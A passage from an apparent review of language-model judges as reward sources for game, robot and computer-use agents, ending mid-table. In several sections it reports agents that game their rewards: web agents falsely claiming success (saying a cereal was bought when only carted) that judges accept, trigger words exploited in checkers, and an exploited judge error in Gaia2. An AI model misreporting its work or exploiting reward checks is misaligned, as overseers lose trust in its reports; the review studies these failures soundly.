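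For comparison, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues trained PaliGemma to choose the robot's actions by imitating an expert. This could also raise the success rate, but whenever it did so significantly, the model lost its general abilities. They conclude that imitation may still be the better choice if only success on the task matters. Training the judge makes more sense when the same model has to handle other tasks or talk to people.

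Adding a hint to the prompt is sometimes enough to fix a judge's poor preferences. In a version of Wordle with altered color codes, the judge's preferences bore little relation to good play until the researchers explained the new rules in the prompt. The rewards then tracked a near-optimal player's values about as well as in the ordinary game.

### When yes or no is enough

Zheng and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for comparisons. The comparison version of ONI could express a continuous range of rewards, yet it did not perform significantly better than the version that learned from helpful-or-unhelpful labels. It also labeled fewer messages in the same time, because its judge had to process pairs.

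They attribute this to the tasks taking place at the very start of NetHack, where agents encounter only a small fraction of the game's messages. Killing a monster and finding a hidden passage are both worth doing, and an agent that does both whenever it can has little need to know which is better. They expect comparisons to help more where observations are more varied. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in the later game.

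Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also used NetHack, but found that direct scores did far worse than comparisons. The two results are compatible if the problem was the six-step scale. Scoring messages from 0 to 5 requires five cutoffs instead of the one needed to sort them into helpful and unhelpful, and the language model can apply each cutoff inconsistently. ONI's classifier, like a reward model, can also smooth out individual mistakes. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the scale was the problem, but Luu and colleagues' experiments with different numbers of ratings support that explanation.

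In one study, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated images or short clips of a robot doing two tasks, using two, three or four grades. Two grades worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not. Three worked best for opening a drawer, which can also be partly open. So the number of grades should match the number of levels the judge can reliably tell apart.

### Learning from ratings

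Luu and colleagues also compared ratings with preferences, using the same judge and the same number of queries. They used the three MetaWorld tasks from Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues' study and four kinds of household task in ALFRED, a simulator where an agent follows instructions such as picking up an object or cooling it in the fridge. On six of the seven, ratings did better than preferences and every other automated method they tested. On the seventh, opening a drawer, preferences did about as well as ratings.

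The gap was widest in ALFRED, where agents trained on preferences learned almost nothing. The budget there was 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task. With so few queries, ratings provide more information because each clip's rating can be compared with all the others. If a judge rates 15 of 75 clips as good and 60 as bad, it orders 15 × 60 = 900 pairs. With 75 comparisons, it orders only 75 pairs directly, and the reward model has to infer the rest.

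Ratings needed a reward model too, and training it was not straightforward. The model predicts the reward at each step of a clip and adds up the predictions. Software then rescales the totals so that they run from 0 to 1 within each training batch. The probability that a clip with rescaled total R receives rating i is proportional to

exp(−(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1}))

where B_i and B_{i+1} are the lower and upper boundaries of that rating. If R lies between the boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and the rating becomes more likely. The boundaries are set so that the share of clips in each rating matches the judge's.

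Because of the rescaling, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing for clips of equal length. A reward model trained this way therefore has an undetermined zero point, like one trained on comparisons, even though its labels are absolute. Whether the zero point is fixed depends on both the question in the prompt and how software turns the answers into rewards.

Early in training, nearly everything the agent does is bad. Many batches then contain only examples with the same rating, and the reward model learns to predict that rating for everything. Comparisons suffer less from this, since every pair with a clear winner also has a loser. Luu and colleagues made sure that each batch contained all the ratings and gave rare ones more weight. They also replaced the usual loss with the mean absolute error, which limits the influence of wrong labels. This change helped the most. The rating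 method did considerably worse without these changes, so its advantage comes at least partly from them.

On the MetaWorld tasks, one study found comparisons better than scores, and the other found ratings at least as good as comparisons. The first study's scores were raw numbers on a six-step scale from a small model. The second study used ratings with two or three grades from a much stronger model and passed them through a carefully trained reward model. Luu and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, but the pattern suggests that how the labels are processed matters at least as much as their format.

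### How a pair changes the verdict

Putting two things side by side can change how a language model judges them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this using four open models to judge written answers. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges switched their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

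When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, despite having the option, but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored the answers separately. A coarse scale makes scores look stable because it produces many identical scores with any judge. However, the scores still identified the better answer when the other had broken an instruction, even after the researchers made the worse answer sound more confident. Comparisons often failed in that situation, especially if the worse answer had broken only one or two of three instructions.

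Comparisons can also contradict one another. On a public set of model answers, Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 8% to 11% of cases. A reward model gives each item one number, so it can't reproduce a cycle and can only approximate one. When several answers are ranked at once, the order of any two can depend on the others. When Tripathi and colleagues swapped one of three answers for another, the order of the remaining two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

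The order in which the two items are presented also affects the judgment, so the usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of queries again. Scoring one item at a time avoids this problem.

These results apply most directly to agents that talk or write, since an agent playing NetHack can't make its moves sound more confident. The judge's tendency to avoid ties could matter in any domain. Two screens that show no progress should get equal rewards, but a judge that keeps picking a winner trains the reward model on differences that don't exist.

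### Choosing a format

Comparisons can still be worth making when there is no clear standard of success. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on everyday requests, with an untrained copy of it as the judge. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, reading the answers alone, in pairs or in groups of three. An answer's reward was its average score.

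| What the judge reads | Judgments per request | AlpacaEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each answer paired with one chosen at random | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every group of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

The percentages show how often stronger models preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. Comparing every pair of answers worked better than scoring each answer alone on all three tests, but it took seven times as many judgments. The pairwise version that used fewer judgments brought smaller gains, so part of the benefit may come from averaging more judgments, which would also help when answers are scored separately. Comparing answers in groups of three brought further gains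 only on the hard prompts.

Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two formats by having the judge make a comparison but give its answer as scores. Their training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to the same request, which avoids the shift problem. A shift can still affect an agent that can end its episode early, unless the designer adds a similar correction.

For mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, the judge assessed each answer separately. With a larger judge trained for the purpose, the average on five competition benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. Tripathi and colleagues likewise recommend scoring answers separately when checking whether they are correct or follow instructions, and advise against forcing a choice between answers that differ only slightly.

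For agents, a yes-or-no question is the best starting point when success is visible in a single observation or clip, when the same few events keep recurring, or when the budget covers only a few dozen labels per task. A third grade for partial success is useful if partial success is easy to recognize. Comparisons are better when progress comes in many degrees, no one can say in advance what a 3 out of 5 should mean, and the budget covers tens of thousands of labels. They should include a tie option, and if episodes can end early, the designer has to decide what reward to give an uneventful step. Finer scales have the least support as rewards given directly to the agent, except on short tasks like those in MiniWoB, where they did almost as well as comparisons and were simpler to set up.

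## Can the agent be steered by editing the prompt?

The judge's answers, in any format, depend on a prompt that a user can quickly rewrite. Someone who wants a NetHack agent to collect gold instead of fighting can add a sentence saying so. In most of the systems described so far, though, the added sentence changes the agent's behavior only after another round of training.

### What happens after an edit

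Editing the prompt in Motif means having the judge relabel the pairs of messages, training a new reward model on those labels, and training a new agent with that reward model. Only the recorded games are reused. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues used the same 500,000 pairs for every prompt and changed only the labels. Labeling takes days of GPU time, and training the agent takes several more GPU-days for each task, according to *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024). ONI labels messages while the agent plays, so an edit requires one new run of about 20 hours.

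Editing the prompt after training has no effect on what the agent does, because its input is the game screen, not the prompt. An agent that follows language takes an instruction as part of its input, so a user can change the instruction while the agent is running. Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, work this way, but they need training before they can follow a particular kind of instruction. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that someone normally has to annotate each new task with the preferred styles before a robot can switch between them. Its method learns to recognize the styles on earlier tasks and then labels the new task's demonstrations itself.

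### Three agents from the same recordings

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues tested steering with three instructions, adding one at a time to a prompt that otherwise contained no advice about the game. They trained five agents per prompt and compared them with agents from the unmodified prompt.

| Agent | Instruction to the judge, in short | Measure | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Prefer gold; never prefer combat or going down | Gold collected | +106% (64% to 157%) |
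| Descender | Prefer going down; never prefer combat or gold | Descents | +17% (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Prefer combat; never prefer gold or going down | Monsters killed | +150% (140% to 161%) |

All three changes are in the requested direction, and none of the intervals includes zero. The Descender improved least, possibly because a judge without instructions already favors going down, which is how a player makes progress in NetHack.

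The prompt without advice relied on the judge to recall the goal of NetHack and infer what counts as progress. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still scored well. Adding Motif's usual one-sentence hint, to prefer agents that maximize the score, raised the score significantly. The experiment measured that same score, so the hint is itself a case of steering. Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning did not significantly change the score, but it changed the agents' strategy in the oracle task.

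### What the new rewards favored

To see what each instruction changed, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues ranked a set of messages by reward and looked for those that rose most from their rank under the prompt without advice.

For the Gold Collector, the messages that rose included ones about finding a few gold pieces and "You hear someone counting money." Messages about doors also rose, presumably because there might be gold behind them. The Descender's list included messages about doors and a hidden door, but also "You can see again" and a message about a full moon. It had no message about going down stairs, which may already have been near the top with little room to rise.

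The Monster Slayer's list was almost entirely about combat, whether or not the player was winning. It included hitting a newt, missing a newt, and being bitten by a rat or a jackal. It also included "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays when the player is about to attack their own pet. Under Motif's usual prompt, messages about hurting the pet were among the lowest ranked. The instruction favored combat without specifying opponents, and the judge applied it to the pet as well.

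Most people who ask for a monster slayer would want an agent that wins fights and leaves its pet alone. A 150% increase in kills could come from such an agent, or from one that attacks everything it meets. The published results give only one measure for each agent, so they don't show whether the Gold Collector avoided combat or the Monster Slayer left gold on the floor.

Motif's reward also can't enforce a prohibition. Even the lowest-ranked messages earn 0 rather than a penalty, so the Gold Collector loses no reward by killing a monster that stands between it and the gold. This may help in NetHack, where an agent that refused to defend itself would soon die, but a user who meant the prohibition literally wouldn't get what they asked for.

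### Opposite goals

ONI's test of opposite goals is better evidence about prohibitions, because Zheng and colleagues measured both gold and kills for each agent. They gave the agents no environment reward and reused Motif's instructions for the Gold Collector and the Monster Slayer, which were roughly "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". With the judge's labels, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. With the simplified version of ELLM, the two agents scored nearly the same on both measures.

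The simplified version is a bag-of-words method, meaning that it ignores the order of the words. The reward for a message c under goal g is

r = cos(E(c), E(g)) / N(c)³

where E adds up the vectors of the words in a text and N(c)³ is Motif's count term. The short forms of the two goals contain exactly the same seven words. Their sums are therefore identical, and so is the reward for every possible message. The full instructions differ in a few words, which explains why the agents were nearly identical instead of exactly so.

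Even when there is only one goal, forbidding an act in the prompt can increase the reward for it. Suppose that "gold", "kill" and "never" have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. If the goal is "gold", a message about killing has a similarity of 0 to the goal, and a message about gold has a similarity of 1. If the goal is "gold, never kill", the three vectors add up to one of length √3, and both messages have a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The killing message now earns more reward than it did when the goal didn't mention killing, because "never" adds its own direction without reversing that of "kill".

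A model that reads whole sentences can represent word order, but Zheng and colleagues found that using one to compute the embeddings cut the speed by a factor of about 20. Such a model might not have solved the problem anyway. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that places images and sentences in the same space, often ignores the negation in a query when retrieving images. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) shows that in models of this type, the word "not" does move the embedding of a phrase, by 31% of the embedding's length and in a similar direction for different concepts. But if both embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.31 leaves them with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so "not a dog" remains very close to "a dog", and images of dogs match both.

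One way around this is to take the negation out of the sentence. *Sky-Drive* (2025), a simulation platform for driving research, includes a reward that uses separate descriptions of what the user wants and doesn't want:

R(s) = α cos(E(s), E(l_pos)) − β cos(E(s), E(l_neg))

Here s is the camera image, l_pos and l_neg are the two descriptions, and α and β are weights. In the example with gold, if both weights are 0.5, a gold message gets a reward of 0.5 and a killing message gets −0.5. Subtracting the l_neg term discourages the unwanted behavior, which the word "never" failed to do, and allows negative rewards. This is enough for "A but not B", but not for an instruction such as "kill monsters only if they attack first", where a judge that can interpret the sentence is still useful.

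ONI's judge had more help than the word-matching method, however. Its prompt contains four example messages with correct labels, and Zheng and colleagues changed the labels to fit each goal. They labeled killing a goblin unhelpful for the gold goal and picking up five gold pieces unhelpful for the combat goal. Since these are the most common kinds of messages about combat and gold, the judge could often copy the answer from an example without interpreting "never". Motif's judge had no labeled examples and still produced different agents, but that experiment didn't measure whether they respected the prohibitions. Neither test shows that a prohibition in plain words is enough.

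### Which parts of the prompt matter

Kwon and colleagues tested smaller edits that should not change the goal. They varied the prompt for the stubborn negotiating style, in which Alice keeps making the same proposal, and measured how often the judge's labels were correct.

| Prompt | Labeling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| "Headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" instead of "stubborn" | 0.91 |
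| Different example negotiations | 0.93 |
| Different explanations, or none | 0.79 |
| Small network trained on the original examples | 0.58 |

The judge did better than the small network with every kind of prompt, even when the style was called by the rare word "froward" or when all three examples had the same verdict. But changing the explanations raised the error rate from 3% to 21%. The 21% is an average over two sets of plausible explanations and a version with none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose by explaining the examples in their own way. Still, someone who wants to steer this kind of judge should spend more effort on explaining the examples than on finding the right word for the style.

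The task description mattered less. When Kwon and colleagues removed it from the prompt for the Ultimatum Game, labeling accuracy rose by about 8% with one example that included an explanation and fell by about 4% with ten examples that had none.

These tests covered one style, and for the stubborn style they checked only the labels, without training new agents on them. Even correct labels wouldn't guarantee a satisfied user. In one negotiation that Kwon and colleagues published, the stubborn Alice keeps demanding the hat and one ball, Bob keeps demanding the hat, and both end up with nothing. Alice counts as a success under the definition, but this outcome probably wouldn't satisfy the mother in their introduction, who wants a stubborn agent to win her a livable wage.

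### New requests without retraining

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues designed MaestroMotif to avoid a training run for every request. It trains a set of skills once, then combines them in different ways. They chose five skills for NetHack: the Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. Preparing the skills takes four steps:

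1. A person describes each skill in a sentence or two. For the Merchant, the description asks for players who negotiate and sell, and warns against stealing. The judge compares pairs of observations separately for each skill, and each set of labels trains its own reward model.
2. A language model writes code that determines when each skill can start and when it should stop.
3. A language model writes a program that switches between the skills during training, following a person's outline.
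4. All the skills train together in one neural network. An extra input tells the network which skill is active, and that skill's reward model supplies the reward.

When a user makes a request, a language model writes a new program that chooses among the finished skills. For instance, the program can run the Descender until the agent reaches a certain level, then switch to the Discoverer until the agent finds food. The model also writes a small simulation to test the program and can revise the program up to three times. The whole process takes less than a minute and costs a few cents.

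Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues had to train the skills together. When they trained them in separate games, most skills didn't learn to earn their own reward. The agent can practice the Merchant skill only where there is a shop, and it has to explore and use stairs to get there. In shared games, the simpler skills developed first and then brought the agent to places where it could learn the others.

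The judge also needed more information than Motif's did. Messages alone were too vague to define separate skills, so the researchers added the dungeon level, the player's experience level and the changes over the last 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to about 30% of its full value. This limits steering in general, because rewording the prompt can't make a judge reward something its input doesn't show.

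MaestroMotif did much better than agents trained specifically for each task, as these averages show:

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Agent trained on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
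| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

MaestroMotif also completed some requests with several parts. It succeeded 24.8% of the time when asked to move between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and had defeated 25 monsters, and then try to quit the game. On two other long requests it succeeded 7.1% and 7.9% of the time. None of the other methods that take written requests completed any of the three. Giving Motif all the information from MaestroMotif's prompts didn't help it on the tasks in the table, so the advantage comes from dividing the task into skills, not just from a longer prompt.

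These tests measure intended behavior better than gold or kills do, because each request describes an outcome that the agent either reaches or doesn't. Agents trained to maximize the game score rarely completed any of the tasks in the table, even when their scores were high. But the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks, and the two fit together well, with the Merchant skill covering exactly what the shop tasks require. The requests were also more detailed than a casual user's would be. For a task of eating in the Gnomish Mines and then going to the Delphi, the prompt included how the two branches connect, which skill finds food, and an instruction to head straight for the Delphi afterward.

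A new program can't supply a missing skill either. If a user wants the agent to fight from a distance, and none of the five skills does that, someone has to describe and train a new skill.

### Steering in games, driving and robotics

Several later systems also do the compute-intensive training in advance and have a language model make only a small choice at run time. *Drive As You Like* (2025) trains a driving system with four strategies. When a passenger says "I'm going to be late soon," a language model picks the aggressive one, within the system's safety limits. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) does something similar for characters in a combat game. It trains one policy that takes a strategy tag as input, with a different extra reward for each tag so that the policy learns the matching behavior.

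The extra reward is potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Because the game's base reward doesn't depend on the tag, a perfectly trained agent would gain nothing by playing differently under different tags. Any lasting difference must come from imperfect training or from conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. A designer who wants the tags to produce distinct behavior would need a reward that changes which behavior is best.

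With a fixed menu, users also can't ask for "a little more" of something. *TacStyle* (2026) arranges a robot's ways of wiping or folding along a continuous scale and has a language model pick a point on it. The model considers its earlier choices, so it can respond to a request such as "fold more tightly than before". Robots that received the instruction directly did about as well when every style in the training data was labeled, but much worse with fewer labels. *Drive My Way* (2026) adjusts the reward instead. GPT-5 reads a description of the traffic and an instruction, then sets reward weights and thresholds within fixed limits. For an aggressive style, it gives more weight to efficiency and raises the preferred speed.

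*Drive As You Like* also found a trade-off between matching a driving style and planning well overall. It compared two sets of rewards for its conservative strategy. One directly favored low speed and gentle acceleration, and the other combined these with safety, smoothness and efficiency. A passenger who asks for a careful ride wants a safe one, which driving slowly doesn't guarantee.

If an edit produces the wrong behavior, the user can look at the trained agent and edit again. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) automates this process. A language model adjusts the reward, an agent trains on it, and the model receives feedback on the agent's behavior before making the next adjustment. In preliminary results, revising with this feedback substantially improved on the model's first attempt. The feedback doesn't yet include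 video, which the paper leaves to future work, so an agent that produces the right statistics in an unwanted way could go uncorrected.

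## How reliable are language-model judges for training web and computer-use agents?

Computer-use agents are usually language models that look at screenshots and then click, scroll and type in a browser, on a phone or on a desktop computer. Training one with rewards requires judging every attempt. NetHack's simulator can report whether an agent has reached the oracle's level, but there is no comparable way to check whether an agent on a live website booked the right hotel room.

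Benchmarks for these agents traditionally use a separate check for each task, which an expert has to write and maintain. XLANG, the group behind the desktop benchmark OSWorld, fixed more than 300 issues for the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, including changed web pages, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. Many real tasks also take place on sites whose databases outsiders can't read, so a check has nothing to inspect.

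Hand-written checks miss valid solutions too. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails. A language model judge is unlikely to make this mistake, but it makes others.

### Filtering attempts or rewarding them

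One way researchers use a judge's verdicts is to filter training data. A capable agent attempts thousands of tasks, the judge discards the attempts it labels as failures, and a second agent learns to imitate the rest. The first agent makes its attempts before the judge evaluates them, so it cannot have adapted to the judge's mistakes. Discarding some good attempts is also acceptable, as long as enough remain.

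In live reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward, so the agent can adapt to the judge's mistakes as training goes on.

### What experts found in 1,302 attempts

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of judges for web agents. It collected 1,302 trajectories from four language-model agents on 351 tasks, including shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts marked whether each trajectory succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. When two experts labeled the same trajectory, they agreed on whether it succeeded 89.3% of the time. Twelve language-model judges then labeled the trajectories.

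The benchmark scores judges by two measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A true positive is a successful attempt that the judge accepts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
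|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, viewing the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, reading a summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Hand-written checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts in a training set filtered by any of them would be failures. The hand-written checks had higher precision but rejected almost half the successes. Both methods can also rank agents wrongly. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded more often than the Qwen2.5-VL agent (42.3% vs. 33.3%), but the hand-written checks and the GPT-4o judge both ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

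Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one task, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

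Judges were far worse at identifying side effects, such as buying products nobody had requested. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with four combinations of page text and screenshots, and in each case only about 7% of its side-effect warnings were correct, so penalizing every warning would mostly punish harmless attempts. More input didn't reliably help. When judging success, the model had higher precision with the screenshot alone than with both the screenshot and page text.

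These models are now several generations old. The figures are still useful for working out what a given precision means for training.

### From precision to error rates

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 300. A judge with 83% recall accepts 249 of the successes. If its precision is 70%, those 249 are 70% of all the attempts it accepts, so it accepts about 356 (249 / 0.7), including 107 failures. It therefore rewards 107 of the 700 failures, a false positive rate of about 15%. Its false negative rate, the share of successes it rejects, is 17%.

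Precision also depends on how good the agent is. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, evaluates an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time, it accepts 83 successes and 137 failures, so its precision falls to 38%. An agent early in training therefore gets a much larger share of its reward by mistake than a skilled agent does. Anyone using the judge to filter data should look at its precision for the agent that produced the data. The two error rates are more informative for live training.

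Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of what such errors do to training, mostly in mathematics and programming. Many of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the software compares each reward with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The agent becomes more likely to repeat attempts with a positive A_i and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

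With an error-free judge, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. With errors, a success earns 1 − FN on average and a failure earns FP, where FN and FP are the error rates. The gap between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

For the judge in the example, J = 1 − 0.15 − 0.17 = 0.68, so the average difference in reward between succeeding and failing shrinks by about a third. The hand-written checks have a lower J of 0.51 because, with the same assumed success rate, they reward only about 5% of failures but reject 44% of successes.

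*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that random errors mainly slow learning when J is positive. At J = 0, the agent learns nothing about the task, and below 0 it learns to fail. Experiments with programming tasks reproduced the boundary at 0.

### Errors an agent can find

The same J can result from different mixtures of errors. In one set of Gupta and Joshi's coding experiments, a model trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The model scored 20.8 when trained with correct rewards. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its own tests, which varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, don't establish a general preference for precision over recall. Its best test score was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. Most settings had only one run.

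A judge that looks fairly accurate can still produce misleading rewards on nearly every task the agent can't do. If all 16 attempts in a group fail and the judge rejects all of them, every A_i is 0 and the group has no influence on training. But if the judge has a false positive rate of 15% and its errors are independent, the chance that it rewards at least one of the 16 failures is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 15%.

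Random rewards of this kind mostly cancel out over many groups because they favor no particular behavior. In one experiment, a model still scored 72.0% on a standard test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its math questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Errors that depend on something the agent can do don't cancel out. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a similar error for answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stayed at 64.3%. An error that occurred only half the time the model produced its trigger did not cause this kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi explain that the harm depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and how much extra reward it gets for doing so.

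For a computer-use agent, claiming to have finished may be such a trigger. The agent makes this claim at the end of most attempts anyway, and it takes no effort. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the claim misleads judges. Its benchmark contains 1,019 trajectories on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labeled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers handled disagreements. The labeling took about 800 hours, which illustrates why people can't supply the rewards for live training.

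Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 judges and found that they accepted false claims of success far more often than they rejected real successes. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on what the screen showed. On 284 hard trajectories, most of which annotators had disagreed about, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the few judges accurate enough to trust, but the researchers consider them too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training needs.

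They therefore trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd, on about 100,000 labeled judgments, with a second training stage that targeted false successes. The models cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the leading commercial judges. The model card *OS Shepherd 35B A3B* reports that the larger one is 85.6% accurate on the full benchmark and 62.7% accurate on the hard part. It rejects 86.2% of all failures but only 60.1% of the hard ones, so its false positive rate rises from 14% to 40%.

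Fixed test sets may still understate the problem because an agent in training can develop behavior that no test set contains. Agents have found an exploitable error in the judge of Gaia2, a benchmark for AI assistants. A judge may also get worse as agents improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

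### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A judge that reads the agent's account first can end up with a standard that fits what the agent did. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoid this by writing the standard before the judge sees the attempt. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, the system they describe, turns the user's request into a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points for each. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also scores the attempt against the rubric both with and without the screenshots, so that a claim the images don't support shows up as a difference between the two scores.

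Writing good rubrics accounted for about half the improvement during development. Early rubrics contained requirements the user never stated, or counted one mistake several times because the criteria overlapped. Some criteria apply only in certain cases. For example, if a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones are sold out, the system removes whichever criterion turns out to be irrelevant.

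The Universal Verifier gives two results. The process score is

points earned / points available

over the criteria that apply. It measures how well the agent carried out the task given the conditions it met. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but runs into a login page before it can add it to the cart gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. A separate step looks for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't want, which almost always mean a failed outcome.

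Rosset and colleagues compared their system with two earlier judges. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The other, WebJudge, comes from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. WebJudge lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and judges the attempt from the highest-rated screenshots and the full list of actions. It ignores the agent's final answer because the agent may have made it up. The comparison used attempts by one agent, Fara-7B. Microsoft's own experts labeled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labeled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks.

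| Judge | Language model | False positives, 140 attempts | False negatives, 140 attempts | False positives, 106 attempts | False negatives, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

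A stronger language model made the two older judges stricter, but it also made them reject more successes. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false positives in both sets, though it still missed almost a third of the successes. Its J values are 0.67 and 0.61, about the same as the 0.68 in the worked example. Its main advantage is that almost all of its errors are missed successes, which are less dangerous than false positives.

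The outside annotators agreed with the Universal Verifier about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, because their agreement with each other was only 0.53 to 0.57 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators saw the system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning probably described problems they had missed, but some annotators may have deferred to the system.

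WebJudge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the labels and the agents. It agreed with people 85.7% of the time in an earlier test, but its accuracy with the same language model was 64% on the 106 new attempts. Rosset and colleagues also reread 30 AgentRewardBench attempts that experts had labeled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. Part of any judge's measured error may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as success.

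### Checking milestones

Another approach breaks the attempt itself into smaller parts. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among four language-model roles. A selector picks milestones, such as opening the camera and then taking the photo. A verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone to see whether the agent achieved it. A reviewer checks for missing milestones or overly lenient standards, and can send the work back. A final judge then reads the whole exchange and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

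The test set had 1,409 attempts from five benchmarks, about half of them successful according to the benchmarks' own checks. With the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis had 92.8% precision and 82.3% recall, which implies it accepted about 6% of failures. Without its reviewer, it accepted about 15% of failures but rejected fewer successes. J was nearly the same either way. Li and colleagues kept the reviewer because they considered false positives worse for training than false negatives.

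The final judge is necessary because agents can recover from mistakes. When Li and colleagues required every milestone to pass, recall fell to 5%.

They also trained agents with the rewards. In live reinforcement learning on 96 tasks, they compared OS-Themis with ZeroGUI, a simpler judge that here viewed only the last two screenshots, using the same language model for both. Success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, rose as follows:

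| Agent | Before training | ZeroGUI's rewards | OS-Themis's rewards |
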